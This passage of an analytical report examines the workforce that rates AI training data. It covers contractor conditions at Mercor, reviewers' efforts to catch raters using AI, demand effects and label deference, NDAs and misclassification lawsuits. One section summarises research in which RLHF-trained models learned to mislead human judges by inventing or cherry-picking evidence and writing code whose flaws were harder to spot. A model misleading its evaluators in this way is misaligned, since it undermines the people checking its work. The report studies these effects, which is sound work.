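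Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the work was project-based contract work that could pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. The company told Fowler that it gives workers as much notice as it can when projects change. These replies explain why whole projects stop, but not why an individual would be removed from a project that continues.

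### An alleged fraud on the Anthropic account

Mercor's managers can also hide things from the company and its clients. Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports an allegation by several former employees that the lead manager of Mercor's Anthropic account recruited his father and brother as experts and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told staff, without naming anyone, that an employee had embezzled money and no longer worked there. The former manager declined to comment.

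In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, a former employee claims that the father did most of the work on a project that required PhD-level knowledge of computer science. The employee also says that Mercor's payroll system couldn't pay contractors daily, so the manager often paid them over Venmo, a payment app, and recorded the payments as "special bonuses". If that is right, an unusual bonus wasn't necessarily fraudulent. Mercor said that its founders didn't know about the Venmo payments, that it had recovered the fraudulent bonuses, and that customers lost no money.

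The claim about the father matters more for the data. If it is true, and Anthropic expected to hear from several experts, it heard mostly from one, as happens when one person holds several accounts. Forbes reports that the scheme came to light because Mercor had paid contractors more than it billed Anthropic, and that Anthropic did not know about the scheme. Neither outlet reports that anyone had noticed a problem in the data.

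### Reviewers who look for AI

OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT, then rate and criticize its replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for 404 Media, describes internal documents in which the contractors train the chatbot to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes reveals roughly where the person lives. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that some gets through.

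A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) added evidence from more documents and three contractors on various OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. These projects can include more than 10,000 people. Some of them review the others' work, and part of their job is to catch anyone using AI.

The reviewers' instructions rule out AI detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. To spot AI use, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as too many dashes) and tasks finished very quickly. They must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because people who know what reviewers look for can hide their AI use more easily.

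The rule of silence makes sense for catching cheats, just as it makes sense for a boss to hide an opinion so that workers can't copy it. But an honest contractor under suspicion can't respond to the evidence and doesn't know what to do differently next time.

Reviewers may not find out whether their suspicions were correct either. One contractor said that people often post an example on Slack and ask "Is this AI?", and that the answer is usually yes, but this is only their colleagues' opinion. Some suspicions are right, since one dismissed contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. But honest contractors have no comparable way to prove that they didn't use AI.

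People are generally bad at recognizing AI text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a study in which human judges did only slightly better than chance. OpenAI's reviewers may do better, because they also consider how long the work took. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who pay online workers for writing reported seeing AI-written responses. Of those 44, about 64% had relied on writing style to identify them, and 32% on strong similarity between different workers' answers. The paper warns against penalizing workers based on such unreliable signals.

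Vendors can produce some of these signals themselves. If managers ask people to paste explanations from the guidelines, as they did on Fowler's first project, the explanations will be repetitive and resemble one another. If the target time falls from eight hours to three and a half, honest people will have to work quickly, and could lose their work for going too slowly or come under suspicion for going too fast. The workers' accounts don't include anyone in exactly this position, and the pasted explanations came from a different project than the instructions for catching AI.

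Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The company did not explain in its statement what counts as confirmation.

### How often paid online workers use AI

A contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and are constantly dismissed for it. On a project with 10,000 people, 100 dismissals could easily give that impression while affecting only 1% of the workforce. Neither Mercor's statement nor the contractors' accounts include a rate. The closest evidence comes from studies of paid participants in online research.

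In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that detects AI text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarizing is especially easy to give a chatbot, and they cautioned that results might differ for other tasks.

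Later estimates vary, partly because they measure different things. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports a survey in which 34% of research participants said they used AI to help answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. The 45% figure is best treated as an upper limit on AI use, since people also paste text for other reasons.

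Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, mainly copying and pasting. They found these signs in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Their groups had only about 50 people each, and they could not confirm who had used AI, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. They found no signs of AI use in a Prolific group that they had asked not to use it.

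Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues had much better data for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly with 712,930 of those workers' submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had answered or materially contributed to a response in 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time. About 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, but the 5% who did so most often accounted for 64% of the cases.

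The 1% figure is more reliable than the 68%. An AI model identified the cases, and its labels matched human judges' labels well but not perfectly. The average worker made almost 1,750 submissions. If the model wrongly flagged one submission in 1,000, a worker who made that many and never used ChatGPT for a study would have an 83% chance of at least one false flag. The same error rate would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the share of submissions with AI help. Only 13.5% of the workers had AI help on 2% or more of their submissions.

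Self-reports seem to understate how many people have ever used AI on a study. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had done so. Other participants reported how many statements on a list were true of them, without saying which. Comparing lists with and without the statement about AI gave an estimate of 14%, which was not significantly different. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of them had used it on a study, they alone would make up 43% of the whole group. Some of the gap may come from false flags, and some from people who forgot or didn't want to say.

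Mercor's contractors could use AI more or less often than this. On Prolific, AI help was more common on longer and better-paid studies. The 1% figure excludes studies over two hours, and a single Mercor task may take longer. The figure also leaves out other AI services, which about three-quarters of the workers used more than once a month. But Prolific workers risked little by using AI. The researchers who ran the studies paid for 99.6% of the submissions with AI help, including all 60 that were known to break a rule against it and had reached a payment decision. Mercor watches contractors' computers and removes the people it catches.

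### How AI use and suspicion could change the ratings

When a rater passes on a chatbot's opinion, the lab pays for a human judgment and gets a model's. This may have happened when GlobalLogic's raters asked Gemini. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, participants used AI for something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation, in 55% of the submissions they made with AI help.

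About 53% used it for a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Reviewers who search for suspicious writing can miss this, because a preference comparison may leave them nothing to read except "Response 2 is better". Requiring a written reason helps somewhat, but a rater can ask a chatbot which answer is better and then write the reason without help. A search for AI writing also wouldn't have caught the contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers.

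The harm done by raters' use of AI, and by the search for it, depends on how common that use is. Suppose honest raters split evenly between warm answers and plain ones, while a chatbot always prefers the warm answer. Suppose also that reviewers correctly suspect 80% of the ratings made with AI and wrongly suspect 5% of the honest ones. The table shows the results for three rates of AI use, before the vendor removes anything. All the numbers are invented, and the warm answer's lead follows from the Bradley–Terry formula.

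| Ratings that come from the chatbot | Lead the reward model gives warm answers | Suspected ratings that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 points | 86% |
| 10% | 0.20 points | 36% |
| 40% | 0.85 points | 9% |

If AI use is as rare as it was on Prolific, it barely affects the reward model, and most of the suspected ratings are honest. If the rate is 10%, removing every suspected rating would reduce the lead from 0.20 points to about 0.05, but it would also discard 450 honest ratings in every 10,000. That might be worthwhile for the lab, but less so for the people who wrote the honest ratings.

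The longer contractors stay on a project, the more likely they also are to be wrongly suspected at some point. If reviewers wrongly suspected one honest submission in 100, and their mistakes were independent, a contractor who handed in 50 honest submissions would have about a 40% chance of being suspected at least once. The instruction to judge the overall pattern would protect contractors more if it means looking across many submissions than if it means looking for several clues in one.

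Honest raters may therefore start to write in ways that look less like AI. A rater who has seen colleagues disappear over suspected AI use has good reason to avoid dashes and polished sentences, leave in a spelling mistake, or wait a while before submitting. This is an inference, since none of the contractors in these accounts describes doing so. The retail expert had a chatbot make her request sound more human, but she was concealing real AI use.

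Such habits would do little harm in preference comparisons, where the lab mainly needs the choice, but they would matter more when contractors write ideal answers or rubrics. If a contractor makes an ideal answer less polished to get it past a reviewer, the model learns from a worse example. If a contractor shortens a rubric because a long, tidy list looks machine-made, the missing criterion affects the score of every answer to that prompt. A vendor could test for this by telling a random half of its raters that reviewers will ignore writing style, then comparing what the two groups write.

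## Experiments on pleasing the requester and on how rater error reaches the model

Contractors can describe the pressure to please a client, but their accounts don't show how much it shifts the average judgment. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have measured a similar effect among study participants, who may guess what the researcher hopes to find and change their answers to help. Researchers call this an experimenter demand effect.

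### Telling people what the researchers want

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, most of them Mechanical Turk workers. Participants did standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in a risky project, or pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. The researchers told some participants that they expected people to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. In a stronger version, they told participants they would "do us a favor" by doing more (or less).

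With the mild wording, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations across eleven tasks, which is small compared with how much people's choices vary anyway. With the strong wording, the gap was 0.6 standard deviations. In the money-sharing task, people asked to give less gave 17% less than the other group under the mild wording and 42% less under the strong one.

A rater's choice between two answers has no such scale, but the effects can be roughly converted into the share of raters who choose each answer. Suppose raters split evenly on a pair, the strength of their preferences follows a bell curve, and each of the two opposite requests accounts for half of the gap. A mild hint that the client prefers answer B would raise B's share from 50% to about 53%, and asking raters to choose B as a favor would raise it to about 62%.

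People also differ in how they respond to requests. In the last experiment, de Quidt and colleagues had participants do a task twice and added the strong request the second time. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change, and 5% moved the opposite way.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found respondents even less willing to help the researchers. They repeated five political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. In the first two surveys, this raised the share who could later pick out the hypothesis by 5 to 22 percentage points. Telling people the hypothesis did not make the results fit it any better.

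The two teams' results differ partly because they measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues mainly looked at the choices themselves, while Mummolo and Peterson looked at the difference between a treatment group and a control group. Suppose 40% of one group and 50% of the other support a policy, and a wish to please adds ten points to both. The difference between the groups is still ten points, so a researcher who wants only that difference still gets the right result. A lab trains on the answers themselves, which would overstate support by ten points in both groups.

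That can't explain one of Mummolo and Peterson's tests, which resembles a preference comparison. Participants chose between two news items, each with a headline and a source. Some had just read that the researchers expected people to choose outlets friendly to their own party. They could have complied by picking the friendly outlet, but they were no more likely to pick it than participants who hadn't read this.

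The wording may matter more. Mummolo and Peterson told people what they expected without asking for a favor. De Quidt and colleagues also found only small effects when they did the same, so the two studies roughly agree on this point.

Inattention may explain some of the rest. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants couldn't identify the hypothesis even after reading it. Gaurav Sood objects in a blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), that this could be why they didn't act on it. But about 65% of de Quidt and colleagues' nationally representative panel failed an attention test, compared with 10% on Mechanical Turk, and the two groups responded to requests about equally. Within the panel, though, attentive people responded more. Raters have to read their guidelines closely to keep their work, so they are more likely to notice a hint.

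Later research mostly supports the view that the average effect is small. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) played the part of a dishonest researcher and used strong requests to push two groups in opposite directions. This never eliminated a result or reversed its direction in a laboratory, on Prolific or on Mechanical Turk. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,254 people on Prolific, using a money-sharing task in one experiment, and found that participants who learned the hypothesis behaved no differently. A 2026 review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson), also concludes that the potential impact is limited.

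*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies and finds an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations toward the hypothesis, but the effect varies widely. For a new study, the paper predicts anything from a shift of 0.89 standard deviations toward the hypothesis to one of 0.46 away from it. A lab therefore can't correct its ratings by subtracting the average shift.

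### When the requester can dismiss you

Most of these participants lost nothing by ignoring the researchers' hopes. Mummolo and Peterson also offered some people a $0.25 bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased the expected effect by 14 points in an experiment about attacking a foreign country and by about five in one about welfare, though the second result was borderline. The bonus had no detectable effect on panels from the survey company Qualtrics, whose members seemed to pay less attention.

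A rater can have much more than $0.25 at stake. Someone who works 30 hours a week at $21 an hour, the rate on Mercor's Musen project, earns $630 a week. Suppose losing the project would cost this person four weeks' pay, or $2,520. If each disagreement with a reviewer carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of removal, it would cost the rater $2.52 on average, ten times the bonus. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and people don't respond to money in strict proportion. But raters who have seen colleagues disappear from Slack may well think the chance is higher.

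Raters also get more practice at working out what the requester wants than participants in these experiments, who read one sentence about the researchers' hopes and leave within the hour. A rater may see hundreds of corrections from the same reviewer. But many raters don't know which client they would be pleasing, and some have instructions to give their honest opinion.

De Quidt and colleagues point out that an experimenter can stand in for a real authority such as an employer. In that case, the wish to please is part of the behavior the researcher wants to study, and removing it would make the experiment less realistic. They estimate that participants in the key-pressing task who were certain the researchers wanted high effort worked as hard as if their pay had risen by 20%, even though the researchers were strangers who couldn't fire them.

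Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to a rater's in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*. They interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers who labeled tweets for hatred of women. On that platform, whoever posts a task (the requester) can reject work and refuse to pay. One worker called being subjective "a big no-no" because many requesters withhold payment for subjective reasons. Another didn't always agree with requesters' definitions of hate speech but said "you follow the rules". A third, with a long record on the platform, felt secure enough to take an independent view.

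For most of the nine workers, getting paid mattered more than their own values. Following a requester's definition isn't deference in this report's sense, but workers still fear rejection when the definition doesn't settle a case, and several said they found borderline tweets hard to judge.

In a separate study of 109 workers, Hettiachchi and colleagues found that people who cared more about acting on their moral beliefs agreed less with the experts' labels. They suggest that matching the experts required workers to suppress their own values. People with strong moral views may instead have read the tweets differently. Either way, a vendor that kept only the workers who matched the experts would lose some of its most principled people.

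### Seeing someone else's label first

Some experiments have tested a more direct influence by showing annotators a suggested label before they choose their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people on Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some of them also saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

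Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With the suggestions on the screen, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, whether or not the annotators knew that the suggestions came from AI. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the software had already highlighted the labels.

Annotators may have accepted suggestions for reasons other than deference. They had 20 labels to consider, so a suggestion could remind them of one they had missed, and those who saw suggestions felt more confident. Whatever the reason, the effect on the data could be serious. A majority applied the label for basing vaccine decisions on data to four excerpts without help, and to 19 after seeing suggestions. A health department that relied on the second figure would get a very different idea of how its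 residents make decisions.

A rater who sees a reviewer's example or a team lead's preferred answer is in a similar position, and also worries that ignoring it could hurt their score.

People are more likely to accept a suggestion when rejecting it takes extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people skeptical of AI found more of the errors.

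These figures had correct answers, so participants could have found most of the errors by looking carefully. In a preference comparison, a rater who accepts the suggested answer leaves no such error to find. A vendor that requires raters to write a justification only when they disagree with a suggestion would give them the same reason to agree. It could avoid this by requiring a justification either way, as NVIDIA did in its preference comparisons.

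Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that annotators who work alone tend to make scattered errors, while those who correct a machine's labels make more systematic ones. This difference matters a great deal when a lab trains a model on the labels.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and tiredness or inattention reverses 20% of the labels at random. A keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of B's, so its share falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, which is still a comfortable majority.

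Now suppose nobody makes random mistakes, but a share d of the raters always report B because they think the client favors it. A's share of the reports is 0.7 × (1 − d), so B wins once d exceeds about 29%. The table compares the two kinds of error. The last two columns give A's lead in the reward model under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Labels reversed at random, or raters who defer | A's share with random errors | A's share with deference | A's lead with random errors | A's lead with deference |
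|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 66% | 63% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 62% | 56% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 58% | 49% | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| 40% | 54% | 42% | 0.16 | −0.32 |

Deference is even more damaging than the table suggests, because some of the raters who defer would have chosen B anyway. When 29% of raters defer, only 20% of the labels change, yet A and B tie. Reversing 20% of the labels at random leaves A with 62%.

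Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors but worsens the effect of deference. If random errors reverse 35% of the labels, A has an 89% chance of winning a vote among 101 raters and over 99.9% among 1,001. If 35% of raters defer instead, A's chance falls from 18% with 101 raters to about 0.2% with 1,001, so the larger sample makes the lab more certain of the wrong answer.

Agreement scores don't reliably reveal the problem either. Two honest raters in this example agree 58% of the time. If 40% of raters defer, agreement falls to 51%. If 60% defer, agreement rises to 60%, slightly higher than when everyone was honest, even though B now has 72% of the vote.

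This assumes that the deferential raters all make the same guess about what the client wants. If half of them guessed A and half guessed B, their labels would have the same effect as coin tosses, and A would still win. Prendergast's yes-men do harm because they know something about the boss's opinion. In a labeling chain, a team lead's tips or a reviewer's corrections can give hundreds of raters the same idea of what the client wants.

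A lab fits a reward model by adjusting its scores until they make the recorded choices as likely as possible. With thousands of labels for a single pair, the best-fitting lead would be the logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's, which is how the leads in the table were calculated. In practice, a lab has only one or a few labels per pair, so the reward model has to learn from features that recur across many pairs, such as length, warmth or a correct calculation.

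Random errors shrink the leads these features produce. In one version of the model in their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues multiply the true lead by a number between 0 and 1 that represents the rater's care. At a care level of 0.5, a lead of 0.85 shrinks to about 0.42, and A's share falls from 70% to 60%. A careless rater can reduce the lead to zero but not make it negative.

Raters who defer to the client change which features of an answer are rewarded. If they think the client likes warmth, they will choose warm answers over plain ones more often. The reward model then learns to score warm answers higher, including on prompts that no rater has seen.

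Training the chatbot can exaggerate the result. Labs usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. If it starts out giving A and B equally often, ideal training would make the odds of A over B equal exp(lead / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1 and the values in the last row of the table, the chatbot would give answer A 83% of the time under random errors, but answer B 96% of the time under deference, even though 70% of raters prefer A.

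A lab would have trouble tracing this back to the raters. Liu and colleagues note that labs mix training data from many sources, so they can't judge any one annotator's work from the finished model's performance. The lab would learn more by comparing the labels with those of a separate group of raters, as suggested earlier for Google.

### Careful judges with a shared weakness

Raters can also share an error without trying to please anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed how training can exploit such errors. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the models' output from before and after training.

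The training rewards came from three sources. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had no time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers first watched people check code and found that these people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, although the problems had 34 tests on average.

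A separate group of people then judged the results. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, after reading the model's argument for one of them. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The last column of the table counts only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
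|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed human judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training made the models' answers more popular with the judges but hardly more correct. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after the model was trained. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained reading model invented or cherry-picked evidence and argued consistently for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

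The judges had no reason to defer, since they earned more for correct decisions ($3 instead of $1.50 on the reading questions) and didn't know whether an answer came from the trained model. The time limits alone can't explain the change either, because they were the same before and after training. The judges might still have caught more errors with an hour per question, and a rater with a short target time is in much the same position.

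These were small models even for 2024, and today's are far more capable. A stronger model can answer more of these easy questions without bluffing, but it might be more convincing when it is wrong about hard ones. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current chatbots. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, because if people reliably overlook one kind of error, a model isn't penalized for making more of those errors.

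### Fewer comparisons, more rubrics

Labs no longer depend on human comparisons for all of this training. They can run a program to see whether it works, check a mathematical answer against a known solution, or have an AI model grade an answer, often with a rubric. Labs rarely publish how much of their training uses each method, so outsiders can't reliably estimate the share that uses human ratings. Many people still work on this training, though some, like the hundreds on Katya's Mercor project, write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics instead of comparing answers.

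Automatic checks shorten the chain by removing a rater who might get tired, fear dismissal or try to guess what the client wants. But somebody still has to decide what to test. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was fully automatic, and it still led to misleading programs because the researchers had based it on the shortcuts that people take. A contractor who writes two easy tests to meet a target time would cause the same problem by accident. Automatic checks are also of little use for questions of taste, such as whether a reply is kind or condescending, where deference is hardest to detect.

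An AI grader replaces many raters with one model. If it was trained on human ratings, it may have learned the raters' bias and will then apply it to every answer. As with Google's raters, averaging more judgments won't remove a consistent bias. If the grader follows written instructions instead, whoever wrote them influences its ratings in place of the human raters.

The medical rubric near the start of this report gave five points for naming a drug interaction and two for plain language. Suppose the rubric's writer thinks the client likes warmth and adds four points for a sympathetic tone. A technical answer that names the interaction now scores five out of eleven, while a kind, clear answer that misses it scores six. A hundred graders who applied this rubric perfectly would all score the second answer higher.

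Before the writer added those points, the first answer would have won five to two. The change affects every answer the model tries for that prompt.

One advantage of a rubric over a comparison is that the lab can read the criteria. A researcher who sees four points for sympathy can ask why they are there and delete them, whereas a vote for the warmer answer doesn't reveal whether the rater chose it to please the client. Missing criteria are much harder to spot, because a researcher has to know that the drug interaction matters before noticing that the rubric leaves it out.

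Rubric writers also have reviewers, target times and clients they can't name, so they can defer just as raters can. For now, labs seem to have moved much of the human influence to an earlier stage, where people can still distort it.

Some researchers have AI models write the criteria, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and a lab could then ask an expert to check them. Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that the expert would accept most of what the model proposed. Their annotators weren't experts, and a doctor might be more willing to delete a bad criterion. But Beck and colleagues' results suggest that more bad criteria will remain if deleting one requires a written explanation and approving one takes a click.

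The same problem can make an AI grader look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human labels on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without help and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, though its own labels were the same both times. To test a grader fairly, a lab needs people to record their judgments before they see the grader's.

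## Contracts, lawsuits and laws that affect what raters can say

Raters are often the first to notice that an instruction makes no sense. Whether the lab hears about it depends partly on the nondisclosure agreement (NDA) they signed and on how easily they can be let go. Courts and lawmakers have begun to change both, but mostly to protect wages, privacy or public safety, so any effect on the quality of ratings is incidental.

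### What an NDA covers

Some data workers can't check the terms of their NDA because they never received a copy. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former data workers in Kenya and Nigeria request their records from Sama and Teleperformance, two outsourcing companies (*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, 2026). They made the requests under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which can apply to workers elsewhere if a company sends their data into or out of the EU. Only the two people who had worked for Sama got their NDAs, and one of these was at first missing the page with clauses 4 to 11.

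Sama's definition of confidential information included facts about employees and the company's operations, which could cover working hours and performance standards. The duty to keep quiet lasted five years after the contract ended. Sama could ask a court to order a worker to stop talking, and could also claim money.

Two NDAs from one company can't show what is typical. The two people moderated content, and several members of the African Content Moderators Union, which is in dispute with the industry, co-wrote the article. But at least one other vendor's terms are about as broad. TELUS Digital's *Contributor Services Agreement*, for a project that records people's movements, treats any non-public information from the company or its customers as confidential. On a rating project, a similar definition would probably cover the guidelines, the target time and a reviewer's comments.

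The vendor can normally enforce the NDA because it signed the agreement. The lab may also be able to sue if the contract gives it that right, or if a rater reveals a trade secret. Vendors rarely need to go to court, since they can stop offering the rater work. At Sama, which is now in liquidation, raters' five-year duty of confidentiality may outlast the company, and whoever buys its assets might acquire the right to enforce it.

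A lab can also influence who works on its projects without employing the raters. Appen's *Terms and Conditions* (2021) classify its contributors as Appen's contractors, not the client's employees. Claru's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* lets the customer reject work and bar individuals from future projects "in Customer's sole discretion". A rater barred under such a clause might never learn whether the vendor or the customer had objected.

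### What raters keep to themselves

In principle, an NDA shouldn't stop a rater from telling a lab that its guidelines are wrong, because the lab already knows what is in them. But many raters don't know which lab they work for, as on Mercor's projects. A rater who worked it out and wrote to the lab would reveal that they had identified the client, which the vendor might treat as a breach.

Raters who can't discuss their work with each other may not realize how many colleagues share their doubts. Outlier forbids contributors from sharing task instructions with one another, and an NDA like Sama's could discourage raters from comparing performance scores. If forty people on a project think a guideline rewards the wrong answers, each may assume that the others understand it.

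NDAs make it hard for raters to prove their experience to the next employer, and they also leave job seekers knowing less about vendors. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* describes research by the economists Sockin, Sojourner and Starr on how such agreements hide negative information about employers. A vendor that removed raters for honest disagreement might therefore have little trouble replacing them.

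Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) also limit what workers tell researchers and reporters. Fuentes, a worker, told AFP that one employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but her NDA prevented her from naming it. In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers' Inquiry*, a worker who reviewed graphic content says her NDA kept her from describing the job even to her psychotherapist, so she said she worked for a call center.

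Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* reports that interviewers for Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) approached hundreds of data workers and found many afraid of what they could say. Equidem's report draws on 113 interviews. Some of the workers who weren't interviewed may have declined for reasons other than fear, such as lack of time.

Labs have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting plans for new products and users' conversations. They also need to keep test questions secret, because if a rater posts one online with its answer, a future model may learn the answer in training and score well without being able to solve similar problems.

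These reasons justify keeping prompts, users' messages and unreleased products secret. They are much weaker grounds for hiding pay, or for stopping raters on the same project from discussing guidelines they have all read. According to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, Equidem wants the companies at the top of the chain to suspend gag clauses. If that meant dropping NDAs entirely, users' privacy would suffer. A lab could instead require its vendors to exempt from their NDAs reports to the lab, conversations between raters on the same project, and anything about pay or conditions.

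### The lawsuits over contractor status

Most US private-sector employees can legally discuss pay and working conditions with their colleagues even if an NDA forbids it, because the National Labor Relations Act protects such discussions. The act doesn't protect independent contractors. Lawsuits over whether vendors wrongly treat raters as contractors are mainly about wages, but they could also affect what raters can safely say.

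*McKinney v. Scale AI* has advanced the furthest of the lawsuits. A former worker filed it in San Francisco in December 2024. The complaint alleged that Scale AI periodically took screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale AI disputed the claims.

King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a blog post by a law firm that represents workers, reports that the court gave preliminary approval to a $12.5 million settlement fund. The fund covers people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026.

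The settlement doesn't decide whether those people were employees. California presumes that a worker is one unless the company proves three things, known as the ABC test:

- The worker is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independent business of the same kind.

A company that sells ratings would find the second condition especially hard to meet, because it would have to show that rating isn't its usual business. Letting raters work however they liked probably wouldn't make them contractors, so the test gives a vendor little reason to loosen its control over them.

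Other cases have produced less. In May 2025, the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI, and another former worker sued the company the same day, according to Gazetteer SF. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reported a proposed class action against Surge AI. Clarkson Law Firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* alleges that Surge's workers did unpaid training and had little or no control over their projects, pay or deadlines.

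Clarkson's overview of its Scale and Surge cases, *AI Taskers and Trainers*, mentions no outcome for either, even though there was a settlement in the Scale case. The lack of a reported outcome is therefore weak evidence that the Surge case is still open.

A worker sued Mercor over contractor status in a Texas federal court on May 8, 2026. Morse (2026), in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*, reported a month later that Mercor wanted the judge to send the case to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so other raters would learn less from it than from a public trial. Mercor also faces separate suits over a data breach. Bindley (2026), in *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, counted at least seven by April.

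If raters won employee status, vendors would have to pay them for training and for the hours they now work with the timer off. Records of how long tasks take would become more accurate, as long as vendors didn't punish people for going over the target time. But most US employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, as the layoffs of xAI's tutors showed. An employee who could lawfully complain about a reviewer might still be fired for disagreeing with the reviewer's ratings.

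A settlement can require a company to reclassify its workers. Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees* reports that in October 2026 a gig staffing company settled a suit by the city of San Francisco by agreeing to treat all its California workers as employees. King & Siegel do not mention a similar promise by Scale AI.

### Whistleblower laws in California and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against certain staff who report serious dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

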